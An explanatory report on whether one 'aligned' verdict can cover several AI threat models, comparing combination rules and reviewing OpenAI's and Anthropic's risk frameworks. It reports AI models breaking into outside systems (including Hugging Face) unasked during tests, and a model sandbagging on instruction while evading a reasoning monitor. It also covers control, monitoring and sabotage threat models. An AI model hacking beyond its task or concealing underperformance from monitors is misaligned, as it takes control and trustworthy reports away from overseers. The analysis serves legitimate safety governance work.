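# Can one verdict of "aligned" or "not aligned" cover several AI threat models?

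## Threat models, verdicts and the rules that combine them

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff, and sometimes outside testers, look for ways the model could do harm. The public often gets a short verdict, such as that the model is "aligned" or that its risk is "low". Alignment is the fit between what a model does and what people want of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. A one-word verdict is awkward because these groups can want different things. For example, a model that writes a convincing phishing email for a fraudster does what its user intends, even though its developer forbids it.

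An overall verdict is a single rating or yes-or-no answer meant to cover all the dangers the testers considered. A threat-by-threat report instead lists one measure for each danger. Turning the report into a verdict requires a combination rule, and two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Three threat models

A threat model specifies who or what could cause harm, with what access, by what steps, and how bad the harm would be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes threat modeling for misuse. Analysts identify plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, assess how much the model would help a given kind of attacker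 beyond existing tools, and use that assessment to decide what level of ability requires protections.

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with a model's help. In fraud, the everyday example, an attacker with an ordinary account asks the model for messages in the style of a bank and sends them to thousands of people, some of whom lose money. Bengio and colleagues count scams among the harms that people already cause with AI-generated content, though there is still little systematic data on how common and how severe they are.

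Unprompted misalignment is harmful or forbidden behavior that a model produces without a user asking for it. A familiar form is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. For example, a model might praise a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. There is no attacker, and the user is the likely victim. The harm in any one conversation is usually small, but the same tendency affects a great many conversations.

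Catastrophic threats are those that would cause extreme or irreversible harm. Companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. A standard example is a person with an undergraduate science degree who uses a model to make and release a biological weapon.

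That example is also a case of misuse. Such overlap is general, because misuse and unprompted misalignment differ in who starts the harm, while a catastrophe differs from both only in its size and can be started by either a person or a model. Anthropic lists weapons production by malicious users alongside sabotage by misaligned AI systems, for instance systems inside an AI company that manipulate how their successors are trained. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models, even where the resulting harm would be the same.

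The overlap matters when risks are added together, because the same event can be counted twice. To avoid this, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, advise analysts to choose mutually exclusive categories of scenario. For the three threats above, the simplest way to do this is to count every extreme outcome under catastrophe and only lesser harms under the other two.

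### Capability, propensity, safeguards and residual risk

Within a single threat model there are several different things to measure. An invented example keeps them apart. Suppose fraudsters ask a model for help 10,000 times in a year. When the model does help, 80% of its scams are good enough to work. It agrees to 5% of the requests. The company's monitoring catches 90% of the scams it writes before anyone can use them. The number of successful scams is then

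10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 40.

The 80% measures capability, or what the model can do if it tries or is made to try. The 5% measures propensity, or how often a model behaves in a given way in a given kind of situation. The monitoring is a safeguard, a measure outside the model's own dispositions that prevents or limits harm. In OpenAI's framework, a model's trained refusals also count as safeguards, but under the narrower definition used here they belong to propensity. Multiplying the 40 scams by the average loss from each gives the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are counted, which Anthropic calls the "leftover risk" in its policy.

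Simple multiplication doesn't fit real cases well, because a fraudster whose request is refused can rephrase it and try again. The relevant propensity is therefore the one under persistent pressure, which may be far above 5%. To allow for this when measuring capability, OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker might extract.

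In practice, a model's propensities can vary independently of its capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated access to dangerous tools and put them under pressure. General capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity, so more capable models were not inherently safer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extended the statistical models that educational testers use to measure ability so that they also cover propensities. It applied them to four traits, including risk aversion, a readiness to give opinions beyond one's knowledge, and a preference for red over blue. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. The experiment supports the claim that researchers can measure propensity separately, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous propensities behave, since a trait like color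 preference is very different from a propensity for sabotage.

The idea that safeguards can reduce risk but never eliminate it, however many we add, is older than AI. Kaplan and Garrick express it as a symbolic equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and illustrate it with an ocean crossing. The hazard is the same for everyone, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

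Developers can set a threshold, the level at which their framework requires some response, for any of these quantities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that developers' frameworks most commonly set thresholds for capability, often using it as a stand-in for risk. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced in August 2026 that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. That finding was about what Astra could do, and did not establish how often it would attack anything unasked or how well filters would work.

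Thresholds can also be set in other ways. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensities or risk estimates. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favored quantitative tiers that link hazardous capabilities to expected harm, modeled on nuclear safety and aviation.

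The verdict can depend on which quantity is measured. In the fraud example, the model would count as dangerous under a capability threshold of 50%, since 80% of its scams work. The same model would count as acceptable under a residual-risk threshold of 100 successful scams a year, since there are only 40.

### What one number loses

Measuring residual risk for a single threat already involves compression. Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a set of triplets,

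R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The usual shortcut is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the products, which gives the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick reject this as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. For them "a single number is not a big enough concept". They also allow the damage to be a vector, with loss of life and loss of property on separate axes.

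Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios also can never be complete, so a verdict that a model passed on all threats covers only the threats someone listed. A critic of a reactor study could always say that the worrying accidents were the ones the engineers had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category for all other scenarios and asking what probability to assign it, given that none of them has happened yet. That record is weaker evidence for AI than for reactors, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

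### Four combination rules

Write rᵢ for the measured risk from threat i, Lᵢ for the limit on that threat, and n for the number of threats.

The rule that looks strictest sets a separate limit for each threat and requires a model to stay within all of them, so a model passes if rᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every i. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European code this way, with developers repeating their assessment until the risk is acceptable across all the risks they have identified. The rule is practical because each threat is compared only with its own limit, so one limit can be in deaths, another in dollars and another in levels of capability, and nobody has to convert between them.

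Alternatively, the overall rating can be that of the worst threat: R = max(rᵢ / Lᵢ). Dividing by each threat's limit puts the threats on one scale. With a cut-off at 1, this gives the same yes or no as the every-threat rule, but it also gives a grade that can rank two models that both pass. If the ratings are words such as "medium" and "high", the overall rating is the highest one given to any threat.

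Under the sum rule, the harms count against a total limit: the model passes if r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ L, where L is the limit on the whole. Toxicologists do something similar with mixtures of chemicals. For each chemical they divide the exposure by the level regarded as safe, and they add the ratios into a hazard index. The University of Texas's *Risk Characterization* gives the reason: several exposures that are each below their threshold can still do harm together. It also gives a condition, which is to add only chemicals that act on the same organ. The AI counterpart is a requirement that the harms be of a kind that one budget can sensibly cover. Money lost to fraud and money lost to bad financial advice plainly are. Whether either belongs in a sum with the chance of a pandemic is a matter of values. (Adding probabilities, or degrees of confidence, raises different problems, which belong to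 safety cases.)

Finally, the rating can be a weighted average, w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where sᵢ is the score on threat i and the weights w add up to 1. MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, explains that weighted formulas are popular because experts can supply the scores, nobody has to estimate a probability distribution, and the result looks objective. MacKenzie illustrates the problem with an industry method that rates frequency, severity and difficulty of detection on ten-point scales and multiplies the three. When severity and frequency have the same score, lowering either by a point changes the result equally, although one of the two improvements might prevent far more damage. An average of AI test scores has the same defect. If the tests have equal weights, a point gained on a sycophancy test cancels a point lost on a weapons test, regardless of how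 much harm each point represents.

With equal weights and a common unit, the average is the sum divided by n, so both rank any pair of models identically as long as the list of threats stays fixed. When a threat is added, however, the sum and the average can move in opposite directions. If a model scores 0.9 on each of three threats and 0.5 on a newly discovered fourth, the sum rises from 2.7 to 3.2, as it should because there is more harm, but the average falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A developer who reports averages can therefore improve a model's rating by adding tests for harmful behaviors that the model doesn't show.

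### Two models

Suppose a developer limits each of the three threats to one unit of expected harm. The developer also limits the total to two units, reasoning that any one threat may come near its limit but all three should not do so together. Two models are candidates for release.

| | Model A | Model B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Unprompted misalignment in ordinary deployment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
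| Catastrophe | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.9 | none set |
| Worst threat | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2 |

Model A has the better average and meets the overall limit, but it exceeds the limit on catastrophe. Model B meets every individual limit and has the better worst case, but its total, well over two, exceeds the overall limit. A developer that requires a model to pass on every threat can release only B, while one that looks only at the total can release only A. A developer that requires both, as the European code in effect does by requiring each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable, can release neither model.

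"Safer" has no clear meaning here because neither model is lower on every row. If one were, no rule would rank it as the worse of the two. The case for A is that every unit of harm counts equally. Releasing A instead of B avoids 1.1 units in expectation, and the people it spares from fraud and bad advice matter as much as anyone else. The case for B is that catastrophic harm shouldn't be traded one for one against other harm, because a society can compensate victims of fraud and learn from the episode but can do neither after some catastrophes. If each catastrophic unit counts w times as much as an ordinary one, A scores 0.5 + 1.1w and B scores 1.8 + 0.9w. B is better only when w is greater than 6.5, so someone who thinks catastrophic harm is twice as bad as ordinary harm should still prefer A.

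The expected values also leave out how widely the possible losses vary. Suppose A's 1.1 is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,100 units, B's 0.9 is the same chance of losing 900, and the ordinary harms are certain. MacKenzie presents a measure that adds k times the standard deviation to the expected loss, where k is zero for someone indifferent to risk and grows with aversion to it. A then scores about 1.6 + 34.8k and B about 2.7 + 28.4k. B is preferable once k exceeds roughly 0.17, so even a mild dislike of large gambles reverses the ranking. MacKenzie also warns that a whole group may have no single attitude to risk for an analyst to use.

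Also, nobody can estimate the expected harm of an AI model to one decimal place, and competent analysts could easily disagree about whether a figure should be 0.9 or 1.1. The European code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty. If the developer sets aside a fifth of each limit as a margin, the working limits fall to 0.8, and B exceeds all three instead of none, while A still exceeds one.

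Each rule discards some information. Requiring a model to pass on every threat ignores how far it is from the limit. B passes at 0.9 on every row, just as a model at 0.1 would, and A fails by a tenth of a unit, just as it would by fifty. Rating a model by its worst threat keeps that distance for one row only. A's rating would still be 1.1 if its misuse figure rose from 0.2 to 1, and eliminating fraud would not improve it. The sum shows the total harm but not which threats it comes from, so a model with no ordinary harm and 1.9 units of catastrophic harm would meet the overall limit of two despite being at nearly double the limit for catastrophe. The average doesn't show which threats the harm comes from either, or how many threats there are.

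### Reports and decisions

A threat-by-threat report can stop at the first three rows of the table, but a release decision also requires a combination rule, because the model is either released to customers or not. Someone has to apply such a rule, even if nobody writes it down. MacKenzie notes that, in general, measures with several values convey more than a single value but do not tell the user how to rank two risks. That is tolerable in a report, since readers with different priorities can draw different conclusions from the same rows.

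On paper, developers' frameworks separate assessing risk from deciding whether to accept it. At OpenAI, staff compile reports on capabilities and safeguards, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, and the published report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Approval can therefore mean that the risk is low, or that it is considerable and the company judges it worth taking. Both companies also consider competitors' conduct, so a decision can change even when every finding in the report stays the same.

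A bare "no" is just as uninformative. A and B both fail under the combined limits, but they need different repairs. A needs a cut of 0.1 in one particular row, perhaps by closing off the one kind of access that would allow the catastrophic harm. B needs a cut of 0.7, and it hardly matters which rows it comes from. Only the rows show this difference. They also help people whose decision differs from the developer's. For example, a company that runs the model on its own computers, without the developer's monitoring, has to re-estimate the misuse row, and the developer's "yes" gives it no figure to start from.

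## OpenAI's scorecard: from one overall rating to separate thresholds

From December 2023, OpenAI's framework for severe risks gave each model one overall rating, which was the rating of its worst category. In April 2025 the company dropped the overall rating and kept separate thresholds for each category. In 2026 a model called Astra crossed the highest threshold in only one category.

### The 2023 scorecard

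OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research with little human direction. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In persuasion, a medium model could write something about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a critical one could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. In CBRN, a medium model could give useful help to experts, and the high level included giving the same kind of help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI called these "risk" levels, but this report calls them capability levels because their definitions describe what a model can do.

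Every category received two scores, one before mitigation and one after. For the first, OpenAI planned to test the model at its most dangerous, including versions trained for the misuse in question and with no protections in place. For the second, staff would run the same tests on the protected model. A sample scorecard with invented results shows a model rated medium for persuasion and autonomy before mitigation and low for both afterwards.

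If a model scored high in any category before mitigation, OpenAI had to tighten security to prevent the model from being stolen. After mitigation, the company could deploy the model only if it scored medium or below in every category, and develop it further only if it scored high or below in every category. OpenAI let a single category trigger these commitments because it thought capabilities in different fields may improve at different speeds, and that waiting for all of them to rise together would be reckless.

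The scheme barely addressed unprompted misalignment. One sentence required dependable evidence that a model at the critical level would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, but models at lower levels needed no such evidence. The sample scorecard did have a fifth row for "unknown unknowns", much like the category Kaplan and Garrick add for scenarios nobody has listed.

### GPT-4o's "medium" rating

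OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), the safety report for a model that handles text, images and speech, applied the worst-category rule. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category, so its overall rating was medium.

That rating depended on a narrow result in persuasion tests. Researchers measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over a threshold set in advance. In a study of more than 3,800 participants, its audio clips had 78% of the persuasive effect of human ones. The model showed little dangerous ability in the other categories. It solved 1% of professional-level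 hacking challenges, and in 100 trials it completed none of the tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive unaided. If the three comparisons had gone the other way, the overall rating would have been low, even with every other result unchanged.

A model with a different profile could have received the same overall rating as GPT-4o. Suppose a second model were rated medium for CBRN and low for everything else. By the framework's definitions, it could give experts meaningful help in making a known weapon and GPT-4o could not, yet both would be rated medium overall. A government official responsible for biosecurity would want to know which model could give that help, but couldn't tell from the overall rating.

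Under the rule, a medium rating in one category also counts the same as a medium in another. It is hard to see why a model that writes decent opinion pieces should get the same grade as one that helps weapons experts. OpenAI described its levels as speculative and did not explain in the beta how staff matched them across categories.

None of this affected what OpenAI could release, because the limit had the same result whether staff applied it to the worst category or to each one. *GPT-4o system card*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's report, objected that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all", since a model rated low and a model rated medium could both be released. When OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, it similarly explained that they had played no operational part in its work.

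### Version 2: three categories, each with its own response

The 2025 framework tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, a severe enough outcome, a danger that did not exist without advanced AI, and harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories meet all five, and each has two thresholds: High, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for capabilities that could create a new kind of danger.

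| Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without a person | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
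| AI self-improvement | Like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research | Security controls |

In all three rows, the instruction at Critical is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI also dropped the score after mitigation. It called its old method of rerunning the capability tests on the protected model "flawed", and now assesses each safeguard separately. The change makes sense. A model that refuses every question scores low on a test of weapons knowledge, but that score doesn't show how long an attacker would need to get around the refusals, or whether the company would notice the attempt and close the account.

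OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and called for remedies across society, alongside the company's own usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and pointed to the beta's critical level for persuasion, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasion but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, now has risk tiers for a related category, "harmful manipulation", as well as for loss of control, cyber offense and CBRN. A model's risk profile therefore depends partly on which of the two frameworks is used.

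Five further areas became research categories, which have no High or Critical threshold: nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging. A sandbagging model performs differently in a test from how it would in real conditions, for example by hiding what it can do. This does no direct damage, but it makes every other measurement less reliable. If a model hides its knowledge of biology, its biology rating will be wrong. OpenAI suggests finding a test that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities. If a model is found able or inclined to undermine safeguards, the argument that those safeguards suffice must still hold. Problems like sandbagging and undermining safeguards don't fit naturally into a list of separate thresholds, because they affect every category at once.

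### Which categories trigger safeguards against misalignment?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted soon after version 2 appeared, called the new version's attention to misalignment inside the company a great improvement on the beta's one sentence. It also objected that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The table shows this at the High level, where biology requires protections against malicious users and self-improvement requires only security controls.

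A reasonable argument for singling out hacking is that a misaligned model has to get past the software that confines and monitors it, and hacking skill would let it do so. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in the cybersecurity row, warning that a model able to bypass such controls could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all its other risks.

The argument is weaker for self-improvement. A model that does much of a company's AI research could quietly bias an experiment or spoil its successor's training using only the access its job requires.

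The framework partly answers the objection. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI says that a model at High or Critical in any tracked category should have a report on its safeguards against misalignment, though it lists this only as a "potential response". OpenAI's approach to Critical capabilities must also cover both misaligned models and malicious people. But a report is less than a safeguard, so the objection largely stands for a model at High in biology or self-improvement.

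### Astra reaches Critical

The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level of hacking ability in Astra. By then, a different unreleased OpenAI model had already disrupted the company's work by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. No malicious user had requested the break-in, and the misalignment safeguards in the cybersecurity row are meant to prevent this kind of harm.

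The two events led to overlapping restrictions, not all of which resulted from the Critical threshold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold until it had set higher standards for the environments in which they ran, and it restarted the main one on August 28.

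Because of the possible Critical rating, OpenAI also paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert staff who can interrupt it. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the additional computing needed for the monitoring at about 20%.

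On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model. Ordinary users got Astra with strong restrictions on hacking, while a small group of testers received access for advanced security work. A program for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack under the standard restrictions and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Under the beta, staff would have had to decide which of these configurations the score after mitigation applied to, because Astra's residual risk depends on who is using it and what access they have.

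Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. Version 2 calls for the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. If those controls count as the Critical standard, the company did roughly what it had promised. But the published framework never defined that standard, so outsiders can't check whether the controls meet it. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

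### What the Astra report shows

The system card rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement, with no overall rating. Each rating is based on a different kind of evidence.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack widely used, well-defended software and supervised it without giving it ideas. It found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made no successful attack on a fully hardened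 target. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests, though it still seems right given what Astra did to the browser and the operating system.

The biological result shows how much a rating can depend on the scoring of refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern. But it had refused many questions, and counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI used these adjusted scores as a cautious upper estimate, and with them three of its four tests for High indicated that rating. None of the four tests for Critical indicated a Critical rating.

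Alignment has its own section of the card, outside the three categories and without High or Critical levels. There, OpenAI mostly compares Astra with Sol. In one test, it gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether the models would attack those instead. Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Based on such results, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

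The same card reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

These results are compatible, because the first set measures how often Astra misbehaves and the second measures how well it could conceal misbehavior when told to. Neither set suggests that Astra hides its abilities without being asked. But "better aligned than Sol" is a claim about how likely Astra is to misbehave, and someone relying on monitoring as a second line of defense would have reason to prefer Sol. The concealment results also slightly weaken the other ratings, since "below High" in self-improvement assumes that Astra was trying its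 best on the tests. A week after publication, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Was dropping the overall rating a good idea?

The release decision itself changed very little, because a model must still pass on every threat. OpenAI could release Astra because its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient in both categories where the model had crossed a threshold.

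Separate ratings are more useful for understanding the model. Under the old rule, Astra's overall rating before mitigation would have been Critical, and it would have stayed Critical if the next version had also learned to design new pathogens. Separate ratings would record that change. Critical ratings in different categories would also require different safeguards. The August restrictions concentrated on isolating the model and watching for unauthorized actions, while a Critical rating in biology would require more protection against people seeking help with weapons.

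The main loss came from removing the lower levels, which OpenAI could have kept even after dropping the overall rating. In self-improvement, "below High" now covers models as different as GPT-4o, which could do almost nothing by itself, and Astra, which fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI included gradations in the beta so that it could see a danger coming, and readers now have to look for that warning in the test scores. OpenAI also removed the row for unknown unknowns, which would have been hard to fill in but reminded readers that the list was incomplete.

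The public also lost a limit it could check. "Medium or below after mitigation" was a crude standard based on a poor test, but a scorecard either met it or didn't. Now safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for giving almost no detail on how confident the company must be, which makes the framework a weak commitment. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests evaluations but doesn't require any, and lets the chief executive decide whether they happen. Much of this was true of the beta as well, since OpenAI's leadership could also act without the advisory group. Still, separate thresholds only help outsiders if OpenAI specifies what must happen at each one, and the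 published framework doesn't do this for Critical.

OpenAI may fix this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. For now, the closest thing to a Critical standard is the account of what the company did for Astra.

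## Anthropic's Risk Reports: four ratings and one overall judgment

OpenAI's current framework produces only separate ratings, while Anthropic commits itself to both separate ratings and an overall one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, requires it to assess each threat, then the risk as a whole, and then whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic has published two reports under this generation of the policy, *Risk Report: February 2026* and *Risk Report: August 2026*. Three of its four ratings got worse between the two reports, but February's overall judgment, that each risk is low, would still have been true in August.

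### What the policy requires

A Risk Report covers the company's activities instead of a single model. It appears every three to six months and takes in all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly more risk of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones did. Between reports the company publishes shorter updates on models that change the picture, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Every full report must address at least four threats:

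- Misalignment in high-stakes settings. An AI system on which an organization relies heavily, and which has access to sensitive assets, commits sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
- Automated research and development (R&D). AI systems replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.
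- Non-novel chemical and biological weapons. A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons. A model substitutes for the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon, one whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

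For each threat, Anthropic must analyze the residual risk. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold and whether its protections meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

The policy is much less specific about the overall judgment than about the four ratings. Anthropic promises to "provide an overall risk assessment" but does not specify how to derive it from the ratings. The policy sets no limit on total risk, gives no weights for combining the ratings, and does not define "low".

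Anthropic must also distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as the company used the term in February, is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to an acceptable absolute level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It can now go ahead partly because its marginal risk is small, but it must acknowledge a significant absolute risk when it sees one. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

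### The ratings in February and August 2026

| Threat | February | August | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | General uncertainty |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Models had outgrown the best tests |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher, though not above low | Filters had not run on some conversations |
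| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No reported change | |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, counts only two increases and says automated research stayed at "low". February's table rates it "very low", so the count should be three.

The two columns don't measure quite the same things, because Anthropic revised several definitions in between. In May it narrowed the threshold for novel weapons to models that can stand in for scarce experts. In July, a week before the August report's coverage ends, it revised the threshold for automated research. The misalignment category, which Anthropic called "sabotage" in February, originally included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy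 code. So the misalignment rating went up even though its scope had narrowed in this respect.

Anthropic had for some time rated the risk from misalignment "very low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Mowshowitz writes that the arguments in the August report still support "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic describes these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

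General uncertainty can justify raising a risk rating, because when the estimated risk is very small, most of the overall risk may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Suppose analysts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.03% and are 90% sure that their analysis is sound. If it is unsound, they think the chance is 2%. Their overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.23%, more than seven times their original figure.

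The rating for automated research rose for a different reason. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains. Other evidence was mixed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and systems, though Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On a test of how far models could substitute for the company's researchers, Mowshowitz reports 62.8% for Model 2, an unreleased model used inside Anthropic, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for its successor, Mythos 5. But Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Anthropic could reasonably find it hard to say how close Model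 2 was to the threshold.

The weapons rating changed because Anthropic's classifiers had not been running on all conversations. These programs, which check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, were the first protection against non-novel weapons that Anthropic listed in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic did not know about this gap in its main safeguard when it rated the threat in February.

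Testing the model would not have revealed that some users' conversations bypassed the filter, even if the tests measured exactly what Claude knew about pathogens and how often it refused to share it. How much this gap added to the risk depends on who used the unfiltered channel. If a filter stops 95% of the dangerous answers it checks, and 1% of all dangerous answers go through an unfiltered channel, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 5.95%. Contractors were probably less likely than the general public to want a weapon, which would make the increase smaller. The Next Web still considers the gap the most serious disclosure in the report, and notes that most coverage led with the misalignment rating.

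### Are four low risks a low risk?

In February, Anthropic summed up its findings in two sentences. It believed that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", and that its work so far therefore passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The fuller overall assessment near the end of the report takes up less than a page, while the section on sabotage runs to 45 pages. In that assessment, Anthropic repeats that each risk is low, adds a caveat about the acceleration of AI progress, and weighs the benefits. The August report is organized similarly, with sections on the threats followed by cross-cutting matters, including the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company.

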